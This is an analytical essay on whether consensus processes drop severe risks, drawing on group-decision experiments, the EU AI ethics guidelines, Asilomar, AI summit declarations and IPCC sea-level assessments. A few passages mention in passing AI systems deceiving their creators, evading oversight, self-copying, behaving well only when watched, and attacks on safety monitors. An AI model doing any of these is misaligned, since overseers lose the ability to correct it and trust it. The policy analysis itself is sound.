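Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the missing facts, but it didn't help groups choose A. When two members' information favoured B and the other two's favoured C, 12% of groups chose A, compared with 24% when everyone's information favoured B, and the difference could easily be chance. In 25 of the study's 56 groups, the members began split three to one, and the lone dissenter's candidate never won.

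Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran a more careful test twenty years later. They formed 135 groups of three based on the members' actual preferences and required each group to choose unanimously among four job candidates.

| Situation before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| Partial information, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
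| Partial information, members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Partial information, members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |

The rise from 7% to 26% means that a dissenter can help a group without being right, though this rise is only just statistically significant. The evidence for the further rise to 62% is much stronger. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of their information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One dissenter in a group of three helped as much as a three-way split.

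The members who favoured the right candidate had only partial information, so they could not have just read out the answer. Groups with such a member talked for about as long as other groups whose members disagreed, but brought up 77% of the information about the best candidate, compared with 58% in the other groups. However, the instructions said that one candidate was clearly the best, and members who found the right one could win a prize. Experts arguing about loss of control have no assurance that a demonstrable answer exists, so their position is closer to that of the students in 1985, who almost always went with the most popular initial choice.

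If nobody in a group disagrees, an organiser can assign someone to do so. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticises the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, a subgroup develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate before settling on a recommendation. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus discussion in 1986, using 120 business students in groups of four. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus discussion, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

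Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found much the same with middle managers, who are closer to the people on real committees. Consensus again produced worse decisions but greater acceptance than dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, which did not differ from each other. All three methods improved with practice. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, attribute the advantage of the two structured-conflict methods to better use of members' abilities. Groups using either method produced significantly better work than their members' average.

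The loss of acceptance matters for a document that relies on voluntary uptake. A company's representatives might oppose a testing standard in an adversarial process, lose, and have no intention of applying it. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups using a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups left to talk freely, but had more personal friction. That friction could make a decision harder to carry out.

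Assigned dissent also stimulates a group less than sincere dissent does. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with role-players in three versions that differed in what the others knew about the role-player's true opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. A likely reason is that listeners can discount an objection if they suspect the speaker doesn't believe it, and a role-player has no particular reason to persist. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, a 2009 experiment with groups of three, people became less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their group had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

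A panel that wants contested risks examined properly should therefore recruit at least one member who takes them seriously and one who doesn't, and give both a formal chance to challenge the draft. Asking a member who finds a risk absurd to argue that it is serious would probably achieve less.

### Discussion can make groups more extreme

Group discussion often moves people away from the middle, so it doesn't reliably soften warnings. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), assembled 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city discussed a global warming treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three subjects the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, while the range of opinion within groups shrank. The shift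 appeared even in people's anonymous answers afterwards, so they weren't merely going along with their neighbours in public.

Pooling information can cause group polarization even when nobody behaves foolishly. Stasser and Titus give an example with seven equally good arguments for option A and four for option B. Each of three people knows all four arguments for B and five for A, of which four are known to everyone and one only to that person. Before the discussion, each person sees a balance of five to four in favour of A. After they share everything, the balance is seven to four, and all three favour A more strongly. Their greater confidence is justified if the three initially unshared arguments are independent, but not if they all come from the same blog post.

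Mercier and Landemore, in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, offer a psychological explanation of why discussion succeeds in some groups and fails in others. People are good at finding arguments for their own side and at judging an opponent's, so reasoning works best when people who disagree argue with each other. Members of a like-minded group all supply arguments for the same side without testing them.

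Polarization is evidence against the simple claim that consensus drops severe risks. A group of researchers who already lean towards thinking AI could cause human extinction would probably become more worried after discussion, and would easily agree on a strongly worded text. A group of product managers might become less worried by just as much. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which groups with real disagreement polarized less and were less prone to underestimate risks. A panel that spans the field is less likely to polarize than to miss its members' unusual evidence or compromise on wording everyone can accept.

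### When unanimity helps a minority

Requiring everyone's agreement can make a group listen. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed mock juries of twelve a filmed murder trial and required agreement from all twelve, from ten, or from eight. Juries that needed unanimity deliberated longer, went through the evidence more thoroughly, and heard more from members of small factions. Juries with lower thresholds tended to stop soon after they had enough votes, even if the remaining members had more to say.

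In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker found a comparable effect on who speaks. They had 94 groups of five discuss how to distribute income, varying the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Women who were outnumbered under majority rule spoke less than their equal share and carried less authority. This gap disappeared in groups with few women when the decision had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women under majority rule, so the better rule depends on how many women are in the group. The same mechanism could well apply to people with unpopular opinions, though their situation is not the same as being one of few women, because a group that can outvote people has less reason to listen to them.

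These findings seem to conflict with the consensus experiments by Schweiger and his co-authors. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore, 2018) helps reconcile them by distinguishing three kinds of consensus. Consensus can be a goal that people set out to reach, a stopping rule under which discussion continues until everyone accepts the result, or an outcome that nobody aimed at, as when people looking for the truth all happen to find it.

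The harm seems to come mostly from making consensus the goal. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups with a norm of critical thought outperformed groups with a norm of consensus on a hidden profile. In the 2006 experiment, the groups with an advocate for the right candidate also had to reach a unanimous decision, but their goal was to find the correct answer, and they did fairly well. Requiring unanimity before a group can finish therefore does not prevent a dissenter from improving the result. It may even help, although the 2006 experiment had no majority-rule groups for comparison.

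When delegates must keep talking until they all agree, agreement easily becomes the goal, and they soon start looking for words that everyone will accept. A unanimity rule also gives a company that finds a safeguard too expensive the same power to block the text as a scientist with evidence of a danger. Courts try to exclude jurors with a stake in the verdict, so jury studies probably make unanimity look better than it would be on a standards committee, where some members have products to sell.

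### Asking people without making them agree

The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polls, in which groups discuss an issue but don't vote on a resolution or draft a common statement. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together in small moderated groups that question competing experts. Everyone then fills in the same questionnaire again in private.

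Seeking a verdict puts pressure on people to conform, so the result would mix the views of people who changed their minds with those of people who gave in because they were tired. An agreed statement also shows only what everyone was willing to accept, while two private surveys show how many people changed their views, in which direction, and whether they learned anything. Estlund and Landemore point out that better-informed people are more likely to be right, but not certain to be. They also mention an objection by Goodin and Niemeyer, who suspected that reading and private reflection change people's minds more than group discussion does.

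The anonymous questionnaires in Colorado showed that private answers alone don't prevent polarization. The polls differ from the Colorado groups in several ways, including their random samples, moderators, balanced briefings and lack of a group verdict, so it is hard to say which difference accounts for the different results. An expert panel could still easily adopt the two questionnaires, one before drafting and one after. If 15 of 40 members privately rated loss of control a serious risk before drafting and 14 still did afterwards, but the final text barely mentioned it, the drafting would be a better explanation for the scant mention than persuasion.

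Small groups that seek agreement can be very accurate when the question has a checkable answer. Navajas and colleagues asked a crowd of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires for estimates such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had some of them agree on answers in groups of five. According to a summary by Downes, a Canadian writer on education, averaging the groups' agreed answers can give a better estimate than averaging the large crowd. Each group can weed out bad reasoning, and the groups' different errors still partly cancel because no group has heard the others. Separate small panels on AI risk, each publishing its own estimate, would be closer to this arrangement than a single panel with one agreed figure, but nobody could look up the right answer afterwards, as they can with the height of a tower.

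In a later experiment on divisive moral questions, Navajas and colleagues found that groups of three could reach agreement even when members started with opposing views, particularly if one member was confident in a middle position. This is encouraging for disputes about values, but on a factual question a confident moderate may help a group agree without bringing it closer to the truth.

### Problems to solve and outcomes to predict

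Whether a group should aim for consensus may depend on its task. Landemore and Page (2015) argue in *Deliberation and disagreement* that consensus is the ideal outcome when a group is solving a problem. When a group is making a prediction, they think it may do better to end with "positive dissensus", a disagreement that remains after discussion and makes the group's combined forecast more accurate.

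In problem solving, people can build on one another's attempts. Hong and Page's work on diverse groups compares this to climbers on rugged ground. Climbers who use similar methods all get stuck on the same minor peak, but one with a different method may see a way up from there and lead the others on. When everyone finally agrees, that suggests nobody can think of anything better. In the film *12 Angry Men*, which Estlund and Landemore use as an illustration, one juror undermines the case by producing a knife identical to the supposedly unusual murder weapon, which the others can see for themselves without having to trust him.

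Prediction works differently, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If n people make forecasts s₁ to sₙ with average c, and the true value turns out to be θ, then

$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three experts forecast how many years it will take before AI models can carry out some dangerous task unaided. They answer 2, 4 and 9, and the truth is 6. Their average squared error is 9.7 and the variance is 8.7, so the squared error of their average forecast, 5, is only 1. Suppose they then talk until all three agree on 4. Their average squared error falls to 4, so their individual forecasts are more accurate on average. But the variance is now zero, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 4.

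Not every disagreement is valuable. A fourth expert who said 40 years would add a lot of spread and raise the average to almost 14. Landemore and Page recommend lasting disagreement when several models of the world are about equally well supported by logic and evidence. If one expert has misread a study, the group should talk until that person corrects the mistake. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Landemore similarly treats deliberation as a tool for solving problems and majority rule as a tool for prediction, so a group can deliberate first and then vote.

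Work on AI risk includes both tasks. Finding a way to trick a safety monitor is problem solving, and a working attack persuades people as the juror's knife did. Estimating the chance that a future system will escape human control is prediction, and experts use quite different models of how AI will develop. A panel could reasonably require agreement on whether an attack works and publish its members' separate estimates of where such attacks might lead. Delphi surveys, in which experts revise private estimates after reading one another's reasons, already do something similar.

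Some of the most important problems in AI safety don't meet the conditions under which agreement is a sign of success. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticises Landemore's broader case for diverse groups because it relies on an "oracle assumption", roughly that people will recognise the best solution once somebody proposes it. That assumption holds for an attack on a monitor, but not for a training method meant to keep much more capable models honest, because the models needed to test the method don't exist yet and may behave well only while they detect that they are being watched. Experts might all endorse such a method because nobody has found the flaw.

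The two tasks are also hard to separate when a group has to choose a safeguard. To decide how long to test a model before release, the group has to solve the problem of designing good tests and predict how much harm would follow if a dangerous model passed them. A member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 20% could agree on every detail of the tests and still want very different testing periods. The panel can publish both estimates, but whoever sets the rule has to choose one period.

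## AI principle documents and summit declarations

Committees seldom publish early drafts, so it is usually hard to tell what they cut. The European Union's ethics guidelines for AI are an exception, because the drafting group published a version halfway through and several members later told journalists what they had argued about.

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines, then for policy and investment recommendations. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that its 52 members came from 28 countries. In slides for the European Parliament, Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, counted 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil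 society.

Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members, also counted the lobbying associations as industry, which brought the industry total to 26, exactly half of the members. They found only four experts in ethics. EUobserver's investigation *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 26 business representatives out of 56 members, perhaps because it included people who joined later. EUobserver also obtained internal documents showing that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies, so the balance had moved towards industry before the group began writing.

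### How red lines became concerns

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial recognition of individuals, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

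According to EUobserver, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger said that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed in the document. Such a threat can work as a veto even when a group's rules don't give anyone one. The guidelines were voluntary, so they could change what companies did only if companies chose to follow them, and a walkout by their representatives would have made that much less likely.

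The list already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" when the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that December, so anyone who compared only the public draft with the final text would miss the change. Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft, in a public comment on the draft, praised the group for presenting the items as "concerns" and not as "red lines", according to *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021). Even with the weaker word, the members wrote in the draft that they "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed areas raised concerns.

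Cost explains the loss of the red lines better than scientific uncertainty does. A ban closes a market permanently, while a "concern" lets each company weigh the harm against other things. Uncertainty is a poor explanation because, in 2018, governments could already score citizens and companies could build chatbots that passed for people.

There was also a reasonable case against absolute bans. The draft mentions that automatic identification can help detect fraud and terrorist financing, and that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, blamed the loss of the term on Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association DigitalEurope. Bonefeld-Dahl described the group's work as balanced, and in DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) called the result a breakthrough by a very diverse group.

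A majority vote might not have saved the red lines either. If the 26 industry representatives had voted as a bloc, the other 26 members could only have tied with them. But they might not have done so, since Bergmann, who helped write the list, worked for one of the companies. *Laying down the law on AI*, from Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, blames the Commission for the imbalance, and the even split supports that complaint. The choice of members influenced this list more than any voting rule would have.

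Within three months the same group was using the term "red lines" after all. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) reports that it appears in the group's policy recommendations, along with examples of AI uses that the members thought governments should prohibit. One possible reason is that the guidelines told companies how to behave, while the recommendations advised EU institutions and governments, which could still decline to act.

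Several of the original items later became law. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which legislators could pass without unanimity, bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. It excludes military uses, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. When a consensus group drops a burdensome safeguard, a body with a different decision rule can still adopt it, though in this case that took another five years.

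### The long-term risks and the footnote

The draft also had a short section on "potential longer-term concerns", such as artificial consciousness, artificial agents that make their own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group explained that a system that kept building more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had implemented those values carefully. The group conceded that such scenarios might be very unlikely but noted that the harm could be very high. It called the section "highly controversial" and asked the public for comments.

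The draft received more than 500 comments, but they didn't help settle this question. Under the heading "Irreconcilable Opinions", Smuha gives the treatment of AGI and artificial moral agents as the clearest example of a split among the commenters, which matched a split within the group. The members had little time to resolve it. They were supposed to reach "consensus in principle" on one part of the text after another at two meetings in February 2019, and the final version was due on 20 March.

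Klöver and Fanta report that the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Their article contains no reply from either. In May 2019, Floridi published a defence of the guidelines, *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, which responds to critics who called them weak or unoriginal but doesn't mention the dispute over long-term risks. The reported threat fits his argument in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible.

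Cost explains the loss of the red lines much better than it explains this objection. The draft recommended only keeping the long-term risks in view and funding research to reduce the uncertainty about them, which would not have delayed any product. EUobserver points out that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's research laboratory at Oxford, but Floridi replied that funders had no influence on his research or advice. Academics who sincerely thought the scenarios were science fiction had enough reason to keep them out of a document with their names on it.

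The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. They kept a much weaker version of the section on long-term risks, although Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had disappeared completely.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the main text | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, self-improving AGI | None |
| Footnotes | Explained how each example might cause harm | One footnote listed such examples and added that many people think them unrealistic |
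| Reason for concern | Probability perhaps very low, harm perhaps very high | Potentially high impact, uncertain development |
| Proposed response | Keep in consideration and fund research | Assess regularly |

The group therefore kept long-term risks in the guidelines but weakened the wording and moved the examples to a footnote. Both changes fall under the broad definition of "dropped". The footnote recorded that opinion was divided, a small form of dissent, but gave no names or numbers. In the post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) recalls working with Metzinger late in the process on text that did not make it into the final version.

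A 90% rule like the one at Asilomar would not have helped. In a group of 52, it would require 47 acceptances, so six objectors could defeat a sentence, and there were probably many more than six. Dignum and Floridi may have kept the paragraph from being stronger, but the footnote suggests that their doubts were common.

The members also made the paragraph easy to reject by combining several claims. Someone who thought machine consciousness absurd might have accepted a sentence about self-improving software, but the draft presented the two together. The draft also assumed that all existing AI was specialised. This was fair in 2018, but in the summer of 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many kinds of task without separate training for each. The group's mandate ended that July, so it could not carry out the regular assessments it had recommended.

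In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger described the guidelines as a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also as the best in the world on the subject. The European Commission credits the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight and technical robustness, with guiding its later legislative work. EUobserver reports that only five made it into the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, because the Commission considered the other two, environmental and social well-being, too vague for a law. Vague wording that helps a group agree on a principle can make it hard to enforce later.

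### Asilomar and the wording of severe risks

Two years before the EU guidelines, a different group agreed on stronger statements about the same distant risks. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, invited more than 100 researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. Beforehand, the organisers collected ideas from earlier reports and sent participants a draft list of principles for comment. Small groups at the conference rewrote the principles. The organisers then polled the participants and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

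Several principles concern severe risks. One calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". Another calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. A third starts from the lack of consensus and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities.

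This wording gives sceptics little to object to. Suppose one participant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at one in a million. Both can agree that precautions should match the expected impact, although the first expects 100,000 times as much harm and would presumably want to spend far more on preventing it. The principle about self-improving systems applies only if someone builds such a system, so people who think that is impossible can support it without changing their minds. These are incompletely theorized agreements of the kind Stix and Maas recommended.

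The principles also don't specify who would bear the burden of following them. "Strict safety and control measures" could mean anything from a minor precaution to a ten-year moratorium, and none of the companies represented at Asilomar had to commit to either. The passage on lethal autonomous weapons calls on countries to avoid an arms race but doesn't call on anyone to give up the weapons. A statement about a severe risk can therefore meet a demanding threshold for agreement if it doesn't specify how likely the risk is or what anyone must do about it.

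But careful wording alone isn't enough. The EU draft was just as tentative about self-improving AI and asked for no more than Asilomar did, yet the group still weakened it. The choice of participants probably explains the difference. An organisation worried about existential risk chose the people at Asilomar, and those who thought the subject ridiculous were less likely to be invited or to accept. The 90% figure therefore measures agreement among the participants, not among AI researchers worldwide.

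### What surveys of guidelines can show

Two cases might be unusual, so it would help to know how often AI guidelines mention severe risks. By 2019, organisations in many countries had published ethical principles for AI. These were converging on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but the organisations differed considerably over what those words meant and how to put them into practice.

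In a larger review of 200 guidelines, Corrêa and colleagues (2023) identified 17 recurring principles. Transparency appeared in 82.5% of the documents, and a category combining reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness in 78%. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared a smaller set of major guidelines more closely and listed the danger of a malevolent AGI among the subjects that such guidelines discuss only occasionally or not at all.

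This pattern would appear if consensus removed severe and contested risks, but also if nobody had proposed them. A hospital writing rules for diagnostic software has no reason to discuss self-improving AGI. Many of these guidelines came from single companies or government departments that didn't need rivals to agree, so bargaining between rivals can't explain why those guidelines omit the risks. A better test would compare guidelines by single authors with guidelines by negotiating groups on the same subject, then look for the missing risks in the negotiators' early drafts.

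Counts also depend on the categories a reviewer uses. If there is a single category for "safety", a sentence about keeping robots from bumping into people counts the same as one about human extinction. In a keyword search, the final EU guidelines would count as mentioning superintelligence, even though the word occurs in a footnote that reports many people's doubts about it. If the group had deleted that footnote but kept its general paragraph on long-term concerns, the same search would have found nothing.

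The selection of documents also matters. Hagendorff included only documents from the previous five years that covered AI ethics comprehensively and had proved relevant to the international debate. These criteria are sensible for comparing ethical frameworks, but they exclude short statements on a single danger, where experts have expressed their strongest warnings about AI.

### Four summits, with different signatories

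Since 2023, governments have met at a series of AI summits and published a joint text at each. The statements on catastrophic harm in these texts have weakened as the number of signatories has grown.

| Text | Signatories | Wording on catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, including through problems of control |
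| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Possible severe risks from models that help to make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international organisations, including China but not the US or UK | No mention of catastrophic harm or loss of control |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the US and China | A general call for secure and trustworthy AI |

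The Seoul text is the most specific. Ministers described how a model might escape oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, and agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which such risks would become severe. Ten countries and the EU issued a separate leaders' declaration.

Broader membership could explain the later decline. If each signatory independently had a 99% chance of accepting a sentence about catastrophic harm, there would be a 75% chance that all 29 signatories at Bletchley accepted it, but only a 41% chance that all 88 in New Delhi did. Many of the newcomers were also poorer countries, whose governments may reasonably have cared more about access to AI than about the hazards of models built elsewhere.

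The Group of Seven (G7) offers a better test because its membership stayed the same. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the group's statements over several years. In 2023, the G7 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that heavily emphasized reducing risks and included testing for models that can replicate themselves. Its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". The main worries that remained were strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology. The G7 retreated about as far as the summits did without adding members, so the number of signatories can't be the whole explanation.

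Kraus gives most weight to the change of administration in the United States. President Biden's government had led several of the earlier efforts, while Vice President JD Vance used the Paris summit to criticise "hand-wringing about safety". Leaders who wanted to avoid another quarrel with Washington may have stopped proposing text they expected it to reject. This would not count as an open dispute, and it would leave no deleted text in the drafts.

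But France's change of direction began earlier. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. About eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation instead. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and Cédric O, one of its co-founders and a former French minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill it. France also started planning its "AI Action Summit" before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Britain had called its own the "AI Safety Summit". A host who chooses the theme and writes the first draft can remove a subject without having to defeat its supporters.

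The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration despite its weaker text. Britain also refused, but partly for the opposite reason, since it thought the text did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. A group that lowers its ambitions to keep one member can lose another that wanted more. In New Delhi, both the US and China signed, but the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, so signing required little of them.

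It is unclear whether anyone proposed including catastrophic risk in the Paris or New Delhi texts, so this evidence doesn't prove that negotiators removed it. Most of the countries at Bletchley also attended the later summits, and somebody could easily have suggested repeating the 2023 wording. The negotiating drafts would show whether anyone did. For now, changed politics and the hosts' priorities are better supported explanations for the summits' retreat than the number of participants.

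Also at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company was to set its own thresholds. Rivals could agree to such a drastic measure because each controlled when it would apply, much as the Asilomar participants could agree on precautions without agreeing on the size of the danger.

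### Statements by people who already agree

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that gave the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement shows that people can agree on a severe and contested risk. But the three executives had not signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute two months earlier, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

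Parties sometimes agree even when agreement has drawbacks for them. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, prominent scientists from China and the West meet to write joint statements. Gardels describes the third meeting, held in Venice in 2024, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The participants, who included Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, warned that loss of human control over AI or malicious use of it could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

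Their proposals were much more demanding than anything in the summit texts:

- Developers would have to demonstrate to their governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. An earlier meeting in Beijing had proposed such lines against systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction.
- For the more capable models, governments could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case, a structured argument that the probability of harm is low, before further training or release.
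- An international body would make sure that countries adopt minimum safety measures, possibly by making access to markets depend on compliance.
- Funds for independent research on safety and verification would eventually grow to equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

The Venice statement kept both a contested, high-stakes risk and several costly measures. Agreement was easier because few of the scientists would have to pay for the measures or enforce them, and because people who reject the premise had little reason to attend. Gardels describes the statement as the first consensus among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, which overstates how representative the group was. The participants also wrote that "experts agree" advanced systems are likely within decades, but a meeting of invited scientists can't establish that their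 whole field agrees.

The same problem affects open letters with long lists of names. In a field of 100,000 researchers, a statement that 2% support can collect 2,000 signatures, while one that 60% support may collect fewer because its organisers publicised it less. Nobody publishes the names of people who read a letter and declined to sign. The Asilomar organisers at least knew how many participants had rejected each principle, but finding out how widely researchers share the view in an open letter takes a separate survey, like the 2023 one on AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk. Readers who saw only the 2023 statement could easily assume that most researchers shared its signatories' level of concern.

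Self-selected groups also can't carry out what they recommend. Members of the EU group represented companies that would apply the guidelines, and governments at the summits could in principle pass laws, but the Venice scientists had to persuade others to act. Gardels compares them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. He credits those conferences with influencing several arms control agreements. The comparison is encouraging, although it is hard to separate the influence of Pugwash from governments' own fear of nuclear war.

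In 2025 campaigners tried to turn such statements into government policy. That September, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They left governments to decide where to draw them. This made the call easier to sign but postponed the disputes that had broken up the EU group's list.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until the public strongly supported the work and there was broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely and controllably. If scientists failed to agree, the ban would stay in place, so their disagreement would protect against the risk instead of keeping it out of a text. Governments would first have to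 adopt the ban, and the largest AI companies have strong reasons to oppose it. Somebody would also have to decide how many dissenting scientists a "broad" consensus allows.

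## Scientific assessments of severe but uncertain risks

A scientific panel can understate a severe risk even though its members, unlike some negotiators, have no product to sell, at least in principle. They have to agree on which evidence is good enough to use, and the evidence for the worst outcomes is usually the weakest. If they can agree on how to estimate the middle of a range but not the top, they may publish the middle and mention the top only in a caveat.

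The best-documented case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that has published a full assessment of climate research every five to eight years since 1990. Teams of scientists write the chapters. Scientists and government representatives then agree on a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, according to Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking*.

### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

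IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. For the scenario with the highest emissions, it estimated that sea water would add 17 to 41 cm by expanding as it warmed, and that melting glaciers would add 8 to 17 cm. Changes at the surface of the Greenland ice sheet would add 2 to 12 cm, while extra snow on Antarctica would take away 3 to 14 cm.

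Ice sheets also lose ice by flowing into the sea, which was much harder to predict. In early 2002 a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Existing ice-sheet models could not reproduce either event. The IPCC authors considered three possibilities for the faster flow that scientists had recently observed in Greenland and Antarctica:

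- It might continue at the same rate. The authors assumed this in the published range, and it added about 3.5 cm over 110 years.
- It might fade over the coming decades, which would lower the projections by 2 cm.
- It might increase as the planet warmed, which would add up to 17 cm under the highest emissions.

The IPCC wrote that it could not assess the likelihood of any of the three. It listed the figures for the last one below the total, in a separate row of the table. Including them would have raised the top of the range by 17 cm, from 59 cm to about 76 cm. Even the 17 cm was only an illustration, because nobody had a model linking ice flow to warming. The *Summary for Policymakers* mentioned an extra 10 to 20 cm in the text and added that "larger values cannot be excluded".

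The greatest concern was the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) compares how successive IPCC reports described the risk that Antarctica would lose ice rapidly this century.

| Report | Judgment on rapid Antarctic ice loss by 2100 | Where the risk appeared |
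|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unlikely | Text only |
| 1995 | Low likelihood | Text only |
| 2001 | Very unlikely | Text only |
| 2007 | Likelihood impossible to assess | Separate row in the chapter's table, caveat in the summary |
| 2013 | Could add several tenths of a metre | Caveat repeated in the text and tables |
| 2021 | Deeply uncertain, could help to add more than a metre | Separate projection in the main tables and graphs |

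The table shows that IPCC authors became less confident in 2007 that the ice sheet was safe. Yet the upper bound they published for sea-level rise was lower than in 2001 for every emissions scenario. The IPCC explained that it had reduced other uncertainties and treated them differently, and that the 2001 report would have had similar ranges with the same method. This explanation is reasonable, but a sea wall planner comparing the two reports would have seen a lower upper bound even though scientists had realised they didn't understand the worst case.

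### Whether the search for consensus was to blame

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement draws attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds. They argued that governments also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus may leave out or play down. Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, had been a lead author of several IPCC reports.

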